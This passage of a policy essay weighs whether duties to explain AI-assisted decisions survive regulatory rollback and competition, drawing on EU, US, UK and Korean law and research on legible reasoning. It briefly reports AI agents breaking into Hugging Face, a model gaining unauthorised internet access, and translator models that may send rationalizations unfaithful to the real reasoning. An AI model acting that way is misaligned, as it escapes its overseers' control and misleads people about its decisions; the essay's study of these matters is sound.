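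Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They send the results to a regulator, and public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database.

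This assessment comes closest to the system-level reasons that Pamuk wants, but a deployer doesn't have to defend the system's goal. The housing agency that began to refuse 6,000 more people could have listed wrongful refusals as a risk without explaining why it considered that risk acceptable. A deployer must update the assessment if the deployer considers it out of date, so the agency itself would decide whether the new evidence rule mattered enough to require an update.

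Under Article 86 of the Act, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on an Annex III system's output can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. This right to an explanation does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and road traffic. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a person made the final decision. An unemployment office in Europe that had AI draft its rulings, as Nevada plans to, would have to tell a claimant what the software contributed, even if a referee had signed the ruling.

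### What the EU postponed in 2026

The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 27, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the same date for Annex III.

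The European Parliament and Council justified the postponement by saying that technical standards were late, that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, and that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. Laux had expected those standards to supply the guidance on effective oversight that Article 14 lacks, so the absence of that guidance became part of the reason for postponing the article.

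The reforms' wider aim was competitiveness. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR* describes the European Commission's target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25 per cent for all companies and 35 per cent for small and medium-sized ones. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI* reports that the EU's data protection authorities supported making the AI Act easier to apply but worried about delaying some of its duties. Because AI was changing so quickly, they asked legislators to keep the original dates for some duties and to minimise the other delays.

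A transitional rule lengthens the delay. If a provider puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A provider that first sells a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new employers for years without complying. Frequent updates may end this exemption quickly for many products, but the exemption also gives companies a reason not to redesign a system that treats applicants badly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

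It is uncertain whether Article 86 already applies. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date also given in Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers written before the Omnibus became law. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the article that classifies systems as high-risk. The transitional rule also seems to exempt the deployer of any high-risk system that entered service before the rules apply, which includes every system in use in 2026.

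A claimant could reply that Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and that legislators would have named Article 86 if they had meant to postpone it. The amended Act doesn't settle this. Until a court does, a claimant would be safer relying on the GDPR or national administrative law.

The Omnibus also removed a small duty to give reasons. The Act lets a provider declare that a system with an Annex III use poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A provider claiming this exemption must still register the system in a public database and name the condition it relies on. The Omnibus deleted the requirement to include a short summary of the provider's grounds, to make registration simpler and cheaper. Regulators can ask for the full assessment, but a charity that doubts the exemption can see only which condition the provider claims, not why the provider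 thinks it applies.

Another change weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who worked with AI had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. They now have to take measures to help employees develop it. The European Parliament and Council said the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The change makes it a little less likely that the person overseeing a system will understand it.

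### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. An organisation could have automated a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The Commission argued that this would give organisations more legal certainty.

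The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council, seem to have resisted the change to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights association EDRi, reports that an early compromise text had apparently dropped the change, and welcomes this. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Neither Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* includes Article 22 among the amendments it describes. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament would begin once it had agreed its own position. The current Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions adopt a new law.

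The Council's position could still affect explanations, because it would let organisations give people less information in some low-rissituations and refuse excessive requests more easily. Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who sends many nearly identical requests solely to harm the company. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council, said the agreement would simplify the EU's digital rules while maintaining high standards for privacy and citizens' rights.

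### The United States

American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons, at least on request, since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, these must be the main reasons and must accurately describe factors the lender considered. The rule expressly prohibits lenders from saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. These requirements predate the Dun & Bradstreet ruling by decades, but they apply only to credit.

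The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, published guidance in 2022 and 2023 on how it applies to AI. Under that guidance, a lender couldn't claim that its algorithm was too complex to explain, or pick the nearest reason from a sample form if that reason was inaccurate or too vague. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both documents along with dozens of others. It said it would issue guidance only when guidance was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens.

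Lenders' legal duty didn't change, and an applicant can still sue a lender that gives false or vague reasons. But she may not suspect that the reasons are false, and there is no longer a clear official statement that using an opaque model doesn't excuse a lender from this duty.

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in consequential decisions such as hiring, housing and lending. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, to assess the impact of their systems, and to tell people the main reasons for adverse decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed it but warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation and deter competition. Legislators delayed the law, then replaced it in 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

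The new version of Colorado's law drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments. Companies must still tell people that they use automated decision-making, explain its role after an adverse decision, and let people correct their data and ask for human review. A rejected applicant therefore loses little, but the law no longer makes companies examine a whole system, so it is much harder to find out what the system does to applicants in general.

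The federal government objects to such laws on grounds of competitiveness. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order argued that American companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win the international race in AI, and it criticised Colorado's original statute by name.

### Britain and South Korea

Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions, and South Korea has introduced new duties. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make significant decisions automatically on most lawful grounds, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide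 human intervention on request. The government presented the Act as a way to promote growth and estimated that it would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years.

The British law treats a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a signature alone shouldn't be enough to avoid the safeguards. But a claimant would have trouble proving how carefully an official considered her file.

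South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, for example to assess loans, must plan how to explain its results and the main criteria behind them, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty therefore weakens as systems become harder to explain. A legislature worried about losing control would instead set stricter conditions for systems that people can't explain. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

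### Six kinds of delegation

The table shows how far these laws cover six kinds of delegation that matter for gradual disempowerment. It includes the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems as if they already applied in full.

| What AI decides or drafts | Provisions that reach it | Who may demand reasons | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit refusals | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 if solely automated; AI Act Articles 14, 27 and 86; due process in the US | The claimant | Appeal bodies and courts, for her case; regulators, for the system |
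| Hiring | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 if solely automated; AI Act Articles 14 and 86, and Article 27 for public employers; Colorado's law from 2027 | The applicant | The employer; courts, if she can show discrimination; regulators |
| Legislation | No AI provision; the EU treaties require EU laws to state reasons | Legislators, during debate | Legislators; the Court of Justice, for EU laws |
| Agency rulemaking | No AI provision; US agencies must explain their rules | Anyone who comments on a draft rule | Courts, if someone with a right to sue does so; legislators |
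| Corporate investment | No AI provision; EU rules on consulting employees | Shareholders, to a limited extent; employees' representatives | The board, and shareholders who can replace it |
| Military or budget planning | No AI provision; the AI Act excludes exclusively military systems | Legislators and state auditors | Legislators, when they vote on money |

AI law requires explanations only for decisions about benefits and hiring. These decisions matter greatly to the people they affect, but a society could explain every refused benefit and rejected job application while AI systems wrote its laws, planned its budget and decided where its companies built factories.

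Older laws partly cover the other four. The EU treaties require every EU law to state the reasons for it, whether a person or a machine drafts the text. The Omnibus itself gives its reasons in more than 40 recitals. A critic can read there that legislators postponed the high-risk rules because standards were late, and argue that they should have sped up the standards instead. But legislators don't have to reveal that AI helped draft a law, and the recitals could be rationalizations written by the same AI system. Individuals can also rarely challenge an EU law directly in the Court of Justice, whereas governments can do so freely.

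American agencies must likewise explain their rules, no matter who wrote them, and judges can apply hard look review to the explanation. But the statute that imposes this duty exempts military and foreign affairs functions, and matters relating to grants, benefits and contracts. Some agencies have chosen to follow the procedure for these matters anyway.

Companies have almost no duty to give the public reasons for their investments. European employment law makes an exception for employees. Companies above a certain size must inform and consult employees' representatives about decisions likely to change work substantially, and must give a reasoned response to the representatives' opinion. If a car manufacturer's AI system recommended closing a plant, the workers could demand management's reasons through their representatives. They couldn't use this right to block the closure, and the town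 that depends on the plant would have no right to the reasons.

### Why the triggers miss the city

If the imaginary city were in the EU, neither the GDPR nor the AI Act would give a resident the right to an explanation of why the city refused the buses. These laws apply only to certain decisions, and the refusal meets none of their three tests.

The first test is whether the decision concerns an individual. The GDPR gives rights to people whose personal data an organisation uses, and Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives rights to people subject to a decision. The budget system may have used only total passenger numbers, and the council made no decision about any particular resident.

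The refusal also falls outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, because councillors voted on it. The Court of Justice made this rule harder to evade in 2023, when it ruled against the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank employee's signature on a loan refusal therefore doesn't necessarily defeat a claim. But the ruling doesn't help the residents, who have no such score.

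The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on a list of uses in Annex III, which doesn't include public transport planning or municipal budgets. The Commission can add uses without new legislation, but only within the areas the annex already names, such as employment and essential services. It could perhaps add software that drafts laws, since one area covers democratic processes, but a budget system would fit less easily.

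These limits are sensible, because without them a city might have to write to every resident whenever it changed a timetable. Legislators could instead make the duty depend on the size of a decision. For example, a city could have to publish its reasons whenever AI contributed to a decision that affected more than 5 per cent of its budget or population. A group of 200 residents could then demand an answer without having to prove that the decision harmed any one of them.

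### Frontier AI laws

Another group of laws regulates the companies that develop the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. If they materially change the framework, they must publish a justification within 30 days. They therefore owe reasons for a policy to the public, rather than to one affected person.

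The law's definition of catastrophe excludes gradual disempowerment. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of several ways, such as a model helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Gradual disempowerment happens as thousands of agencies and companies each hand a little more work to AI, without any single event that would qualify as an incident.

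The AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models are written more broadly, covering systemic risks, which can include serious negative effects on society as a whole. But the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, concentrates on four risks: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model. That doesn't describe the city, which can shut down its budget system at any time but has nobody who remembers how to write a budget without it.

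Even with a wider definition, a model's developer would be poorly placed to assess this risk because it doesn't know whether a city has kept its transport officials, how often the councillors reject a plan, or whether another supplier could take over. Those facts belong in an assessment by the city. Article 27 would be a natural place for them if it covered budget systems and required an assessment of dependence as well as fundamental rights.

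### In defence of laws about individual harm

It may be unfair to criticise these laws for missing a problem they were not meant to solve. Legislators wanted to protect people from discrimination, mistakes and arbitrary treatment, which AI systems already cause. They can define a wrongly refused loan, a court can put it right, and voters can see why it matters. A law against the loss of collective influence would be much harder to write.

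These laws may also indirectly help preserve collective control. From December 2027, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and deployers must keep these logs for at least six months. Regulators will have to hire people who can examine such systems, and judges will learn to question companies about them. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a regulator, so a charity doesn't have to find an affected claimant first. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can also obtain documents about a system. Under the Omnibus, they must now request these through the regulator, which must provide access without undue delay.

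Uber drivers have shown how people can combine their individual rights. With their union's support, several used the GDPR to ask how the company's software set their pay and why it had closed some of their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the closures. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of them was little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions. Each driver had asked only about his own case, but the answers could help all of them bargain over how the app treats them.

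The Council's proposal on excessive requests could make this tactic riskier. A union that organises a thousand identical requests so it can compare the answers doesn't have the sole intent of causing harm. But a company could claim that it does, and the drivers might spend a year in court before receiving any information.

The defence is strongest where institutions already exist, as they do for the GDPR. Its regulators, case law and experienced lawyers led to the Dun & Bradstreet ruling without any new statute. The defence is weaker for the AI Act, which won't require logs and assessments for benefits and hiring systems until the end of 2027. Many systems that public authorities are already using by then won't have to comply until 2030, and agencies could retire many experienced staff in the meantime.

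Explaining individual cases may also teach an agency the wrong habits. An agency that answers 10,000 requests under Article 86 will become good at writing letters about single decisions, and may buy software to write them. It won't learn to explain why its refusal rate rose from 8 to 11 per cent unless someone with the power to demand an explanation does so.

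## Whether the duty survives competitive pressure

Even if a legislature gave someone the power to demand explanations of how agencies and companies use AI, institutions elsewhere could still operate without giving them. The imaginary city, for example, could lose firms and families to a neighbour that drops the requirement and lowers its taxes. Premise 7 is that the duty survives this competition.

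### How institutions that explain lose ground

A lender that skips giving true reasons can approve a loan in seconds, while a careful one takes a day. Borrowers in a hurry choose the faster lender, which grows and can afford better software. The careful lender's managers may believe in giving explanations and still stop doing so in the first year the lender loses money.

States face the same pressure, with no government above them that could bind them all. An army whose officers insist on understanding each AI recommendation may lose to one whose officers don't. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that if some countries give up part of what AI could earn them to keep their people in charge, the strongest economies may end up in the countries where people have the least influence.

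Kulveit and colleagues concede that competitive pressure is a serious problem for any measure that limits AI, such as compulsory human oversight. These measures often sacrifice something valuable, and the more they sacrifice, the harder companies will try to get round them. They are also much less effective unless most countries adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect them to be mostly stopgaps, though perhaps important ones. They list understandable AI separately, as a way to strengthen human influence. But a duty to give reasons has the same weakness wherever it stops an institution from using a system nobody can explain.

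The duty can also disappear before any careful firm goes bankrupt. Managers who see a less careful rival growing may copy it, and legislators who fear for the companies in their jurisdiction may weaken the law, as several have since 2025.

### Two per cent or twenty

How quickly firms that don't give reasons catch up with firms that do depends on how much faster they grow. Suppose the firms that give reasons start with 90 per cent of a market's output and their rivals with 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one. If the rivals' output grows by a fraction *g* each year relative to the other group's, the two groups produce the same amount after ln 9 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

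If the rivals grow 2 per cent faster, this takes about 111 years. If they grow 20 per cent faster, it takes about 12, and after another 12 the careful firms have 10 per cent of the market. Legislators have plenty of time to respond in the first case but very little in the second, given that the EU will have taken more than six years to get from a proposed AI Act to working rules for most high-risk systems.

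A simple example shows how the legibility cost could produce such a gap. Suppose every firm reinvests all its revenue, and each £100 spent on production brings in £110. A firm that must also spend £2 on explanations spends £102 to earn the same £110, so its rivals gain exactly 2 per cent on it each time they reinvest. For a gap of 20 per cent, explanations would have to add £20, and the firm would shrink because it would be spending £120 to earn £110.

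Real markets can move faster or slower than this. A price difference of 2 per cent could ruin a firm within months if customers always buy the cheapest of several identical products, but it might make no difference for decades if they seldom compare prices. Imitation also speeds the shift away from careful firms. If 5 per cent of the remaining careful firms, measured by output, dropped the practice each year, the two groups would be equal in output in under 12 years even if they grew at the same rate. An enforced law prevents this imitation at home but does not restrain foreign rivals.

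Public agencies face less competitive pressure because people can't, for example, take their tax returns to a competing tax office. The pressure on agencies comes mainly from budgets and targets, and the government that imposes the duty also controls those.

### What readable reasoning costs

One disadvantage of making a model's reasoning easier to follow is that the model performs worse. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured this loss on school maths problems and called it a "legibility tax". They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

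Kirchner and his co-authors then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to judge whether a solution was correct. The large model had to write either correct solutions that convinced the verifier or wrong ones that fooled it. After several rounds the verifier was harder to fool, and people could check the honest solutions as easily as those the model wrote before any of this training. But the model solved only 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained for correctness alone, according to Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026).

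Few businesses could accept losing 20 percentage points of accuracy. Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. In their experiment, the solver alone got 57.0 per cent of problems right, and the solver and translator together got 56.9 per cent. A single model trained using roughly the method of Kirchner and colleagues got 22.3 per cent.

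Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suspect that the single model did badly partly because it had to write its proof without reasoning first. Even so, the result suggests that much of the legibility tax comes from asking one model to do two jobs.

The accuracy figures don't show whether the translator's explanation matches the solver's reasoning. Kim and Lee call the translator faithful when its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8 per cent of the time, but the two models may have reached that answer in different ways. This doesn't matter in mathematics, where a proof is valid however someone found it. It matters a great deal for the city's planning system, because a translator could keep the system's decisions accurate and still send applicants rationalizations. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged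 this limit. They wanted people to be able to check whether a solution is right, whatever reasoning had produced it.

So far, newer models seem to lose less performance when their reasoning is kept readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek found its models mixing languages while reasoning and rewarded them for keeping to one. When the company tested this reward on a smaller model, maths scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI model grade the reasoning of several leading models on hard problems. The grader rated the reasoning as easy to follow and fairly complete, although nothing in the test required it to be. If developers get readable reasoning without extra effort, requiring it would add almost no burden.

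Emmons and colleagues warn that a change in training methods or model design could make models' reasoning unreadable. Suppose a developer finds that a model works much better when it reasons in numbers that don't correspond to words. Keeping reasoning readable would then mean giving up everything the new design could do better, and competitors would be under pressure to adopt that design within months.

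Existing models show signs of a trade-off between accuracy and how much their reasoning helps weaker models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave two much weaker models the first part of each piece and checked whether this helped them reach the right answer. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to be somewhat less helpful (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate of the 12, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in helpfulness.

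In Roytburg and colleagues' comparison, the model whose reasoning most helped weaker AI models, Kimi-K2-Thinking, was also the third most accurate, so a model can be both accurate and helpful to weaker readers. A person might have more trouble than those models did with Kimi's long, repetitive reasoning. The study compared finished models, so it can't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by training one to reason more clearly. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak link between a model's ability and how well others can monitor its reasoning, and the direction varied with the model and the task. One model version that was especially easy to monitor performed substantially worse.

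The measured loss from requiring readability therefore ranges from almost nothing to disastrous, depending on the method and the model. Nobody has measured it for benefit claims or loans. The experiments also tested only readability. A duty to give the reasons that actually produced a decision requires further testing, such as rerunning decisions with one fact changed, which adds expense.

### What human review costs

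Human labor is likely to be the most expensive part of the duty. Officials estimate that producing one of Nevada's AI-drafted rulings takes three to seven times as long with a referee's review as without it. If the tool gets faster and the referee doesn't, that ratio will rise, so the duty may look more wasteful every year even though the review itself takes no longer.

The financial cost can be modest. The 100 people needed to check a tax authority's million decisions a year would cost £5 million at £50,000 each, or £5 a decision. A lender could easily add £5 to the price of a mortgage, but an online platform that removes millions of posts could not spend £5 on each.

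Reading the random sample of 299 decisions would cost the authority only about £1,500, or less than a fifth of a penny for each decision it issues, and wouldn't delay anyone's tax bill. Sampling would do little for a taxpayer whose file contains a mistake, but competition makes review before a decision much harder to sustain than sampling afterwards. A legislature that expects strong competition should therefore reserve advance review for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as taking a child into care.

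### A simulation of irreversible loss

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates institutions that delegate decisions to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. In the simulation, people permanently lose the ability to challenge the AI after 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as public registers for contesting decisions delay this loss to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it.

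The result follows from the model's main equation:

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ (1 − *δD*ₜ − *αU*ₜ)

Here *C* is people's capacity to contest the AI's recommendations and *D* is the share of decisions they delegate. *U* is 1 in a year when they don't use their capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo assumes that delegation erodes capacity by up to 8 per cent a year (*δ*) and that disuse erodes it by another 9 per cent (*α*). If people delegate everything, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year, and about 6 per cent of it is left after 15 years.

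The expression in brackets cannot exceed 1, so capacity can never recover. A safeguard that reduces delegation without ending it can only slow the decline. If the institution instead trained enough staff each year to restore 5 per cent of its original capacity, then even with everything delegated, capacity would settle at about 29 per cent of its starting level rather than fall to zero. Whether 29 per cent is enough depends on where the point of no return lies.

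Sahoo also tries other erosion rates, which move the point of no return to 40 to 50 years if erosion is slow and 8 to 12 years if it is fast. He is reassured that the institution reaches that point in every version, but this happens because every version uses the same equation. With his slowest rates, the training programme above would prevent any decline.

Sahoo offers American federal spending as evidence. By his classification, spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and never recovered after the financial crisis. He describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spent well over two trillion dollars in 2007. The figures also have nothing to do with delegation to AI. He acknowledges that his rates are uncertain and that one country's budget isn't enough to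 validate the model.

The simulation therefore can't show that a duty to give reasons would only delay the loss of control. It also has no rival institutions, so it doesn't test premise 7 directly. His preferred remedy is relevant to competition, though. He wants some major decisions to be reserved for slow human deliberation, and long-term work to have budgets that can't be spent on crises. He accepts that this is wasteful. If competition removes the most burdensome safeguards first, it would remove these before the registers.

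### When explaining pays

Institutions that give reasons for their decisions can recover some of the cost, because explanations expose mistakes. A bank that wrongly rejects a reliable borrower loses the interest she would have paid, so it gains from an explanation that reveals the error. A benefits office that wrongly refuses a claimant saves money. Competition and tight budgets therefore encourage institutions to find the mistakes that lose them money, and to leave it to the law to deal with mistakes that harm only other people.

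Liability can make an institution pay for harm to others as well. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over incidents that included a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's claim that this was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Companies that expect such lawsuits have a motive to find out why their systems act as they do. But a written explanation can help the plaintiff, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to record less. Courts could reverse that incentive by holding missing records against the company that should have kept them.

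Customers, lenders and employees may also reward firms that explain themselves. A bank asked to finance a factory might refuse to lend until it learned why the company's AI had chosen the site. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a similar effect in hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The evidence is also one executive's account of his own company. Skilled AI researchers can choose between employers, which gives them influence that people claiming unemployment benefit don't have.

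AI makes explanation cheaper because it can draft letters, search files for missing evidence, and run tests on decisions. This is probably the best reason to think that some form of the duty will survive. However, a firm under competitive pressure will choose the cheapest form that satisfies the law, and a fluent letter costs much less than an honest investigation of what produced the decision. Competition may therefore leave every applicant with a well-written explanation that nobody is responsible for checking.

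### Financial disclosure

Other costly duties have survived competition for decades. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. These accounts are expensive to prepare and give competitors useful information, and before the law some companies kept even their sales figures secret. Once every listed company had to publish accounts, none could gain an advantage over the others by withholding them.

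The law requiring outside audits built on existing practice. The economist George Benston found that about four in five companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had outside auditors in 1926, well before Congress required them. Investors wanted to know how companies had used their money, and they could invest elsewhere.

In 1964 Congress extended the disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. "Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments" (Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) found that shares of the companies most affected outperformed comparable shares by roughly 10 per cent or more between the proposal and the date the law took effect. Investors apparently thought the information was worth more than it cost to provide.

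A later extension was less successful. From 1999, companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small firms, had to file the same reports. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz found that most of the companies that hadn't been filing left for a less regulated market, so a duty that covers only one market can drive firms into another.

Cost also mattered when Congress responded to the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron by requiring auditors to check companies' internal financial controls as well as their accounts. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, companies with average revenue of about $5 billion reported spending an average of $4.4 million to comply in the first year, or under 0.1 per cent of revenue. If avoiding that cost made rivals grow 0.1 per cent faster, they would need more than 2,000 years to catch up in the example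 above. The burden was relatively heavier for small companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest from the auditor's check.

A duty can survive without achieving its purpose, as Enron showed by publishing audited accounts for years before it collapsed. Financial disclosure also had an advantage that a duty to give reasons may lack. Investors read the accounts because their own money is at stake, while the residents of the outer districts have no shares in the city to sell.

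Legislators could still copy one feature of American disclosure rules, which bind any company that wants to list shares in the United States, including foreign ones. A country could likewise require an explanation for every loan offered to its residents, wherever the lender keeps its software. A lender could then not avoid the duty on those loans by moving to a country without it.

This works less well for decisions inside a company. If a foreign carmaker can sell cheaper cars because an unexplained system plans its factories, no one can tell from the cars how the factories were planned. A country that wanted to protect its own carmakers would have to question foreign ones about their internal decisions, or persuade their governments to impose the same duty. Corporate investment, which AI law already leaves almost untouched, is therefore one of the areas where competition would put the most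 pressure on a duty.

### The 2026 statements on pacing AI

Only an agreement between states could remove the advantage of not giving reasons, and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. A government can read another government's published reasons but can't easily find out whether they are the real ones, and military planners wouldn't publish theirs at all.

AI companies began to discuss a similar problem publicly in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It described every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace, but they did not commit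 themselves or their employers to slowing down.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, may build AI above a specified capability level. The group previously published a plan that put international coordination first, but now suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and that companies must improve their models more slowly. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic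 would also wait 14 days before using that model for research to make later models more capable (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*).

These steps show that a company can voluntarily accept some competitive disadvantage, but they are small compared with how fast the company is moving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped all development for six weeks would still get about 1.8 times as much done in a year as before. Anthropic won't stop all development, since it is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay.

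Anthropic removed a lot of detail from METR's published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that describing them could show others how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but the missing detail makes METR's work harder to check. Competition can therefore lead a company to withhold an explanation even when it invited the investigation.

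Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for such a law. The Business Times reports that he wants developers to assess their models' risks and let in outside evaluators, and the government to have the power to halt a model that has become too powerful to contain. He would also extend the waiting period to between 60 and 90 days for every developer.

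OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and common standards so that companies that take time over safety don't lose out to faster ones. OpenAI said that its pause in September, after a model gained unauthorised internet access, had hurt it competitively. Both companies are among the richest in the industry, yet they are asking for laws because they doubt they can be careful alone without falling behind. This is fairly strong evidence that a lone city or bank would struggle too. Their support doesn't prove that the rules are good, because both have an interest in rules that smaller competitors would find harder to meet.

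Companies can also do less than they voluntarily promised. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. About nine weeks later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI instead linked the arrangement to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan a joint standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

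None of these steps commits a company or government to explain the decisions it makes with AI. They concern how quickly and safely developers build new models, but a city could hand control of its entire budget to an existing one. Slower development would still give institutions more time to train staff and test their systems. Outside evaluators with real access could also provide a template for auditing the institutions that use AI, if legislators required such audits.

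The imaginary city and its rival next door answer to the same national legislature, so the city doesn't have to wait for an agreement between AI companies or between states. One law could require every city to publish its reasons for large decisions made with AI and pay for auditors to test a sample of them. The neighbouring city would then gain nothing by withholding its reasons, unless it persuaded the legislature to repeal the law.
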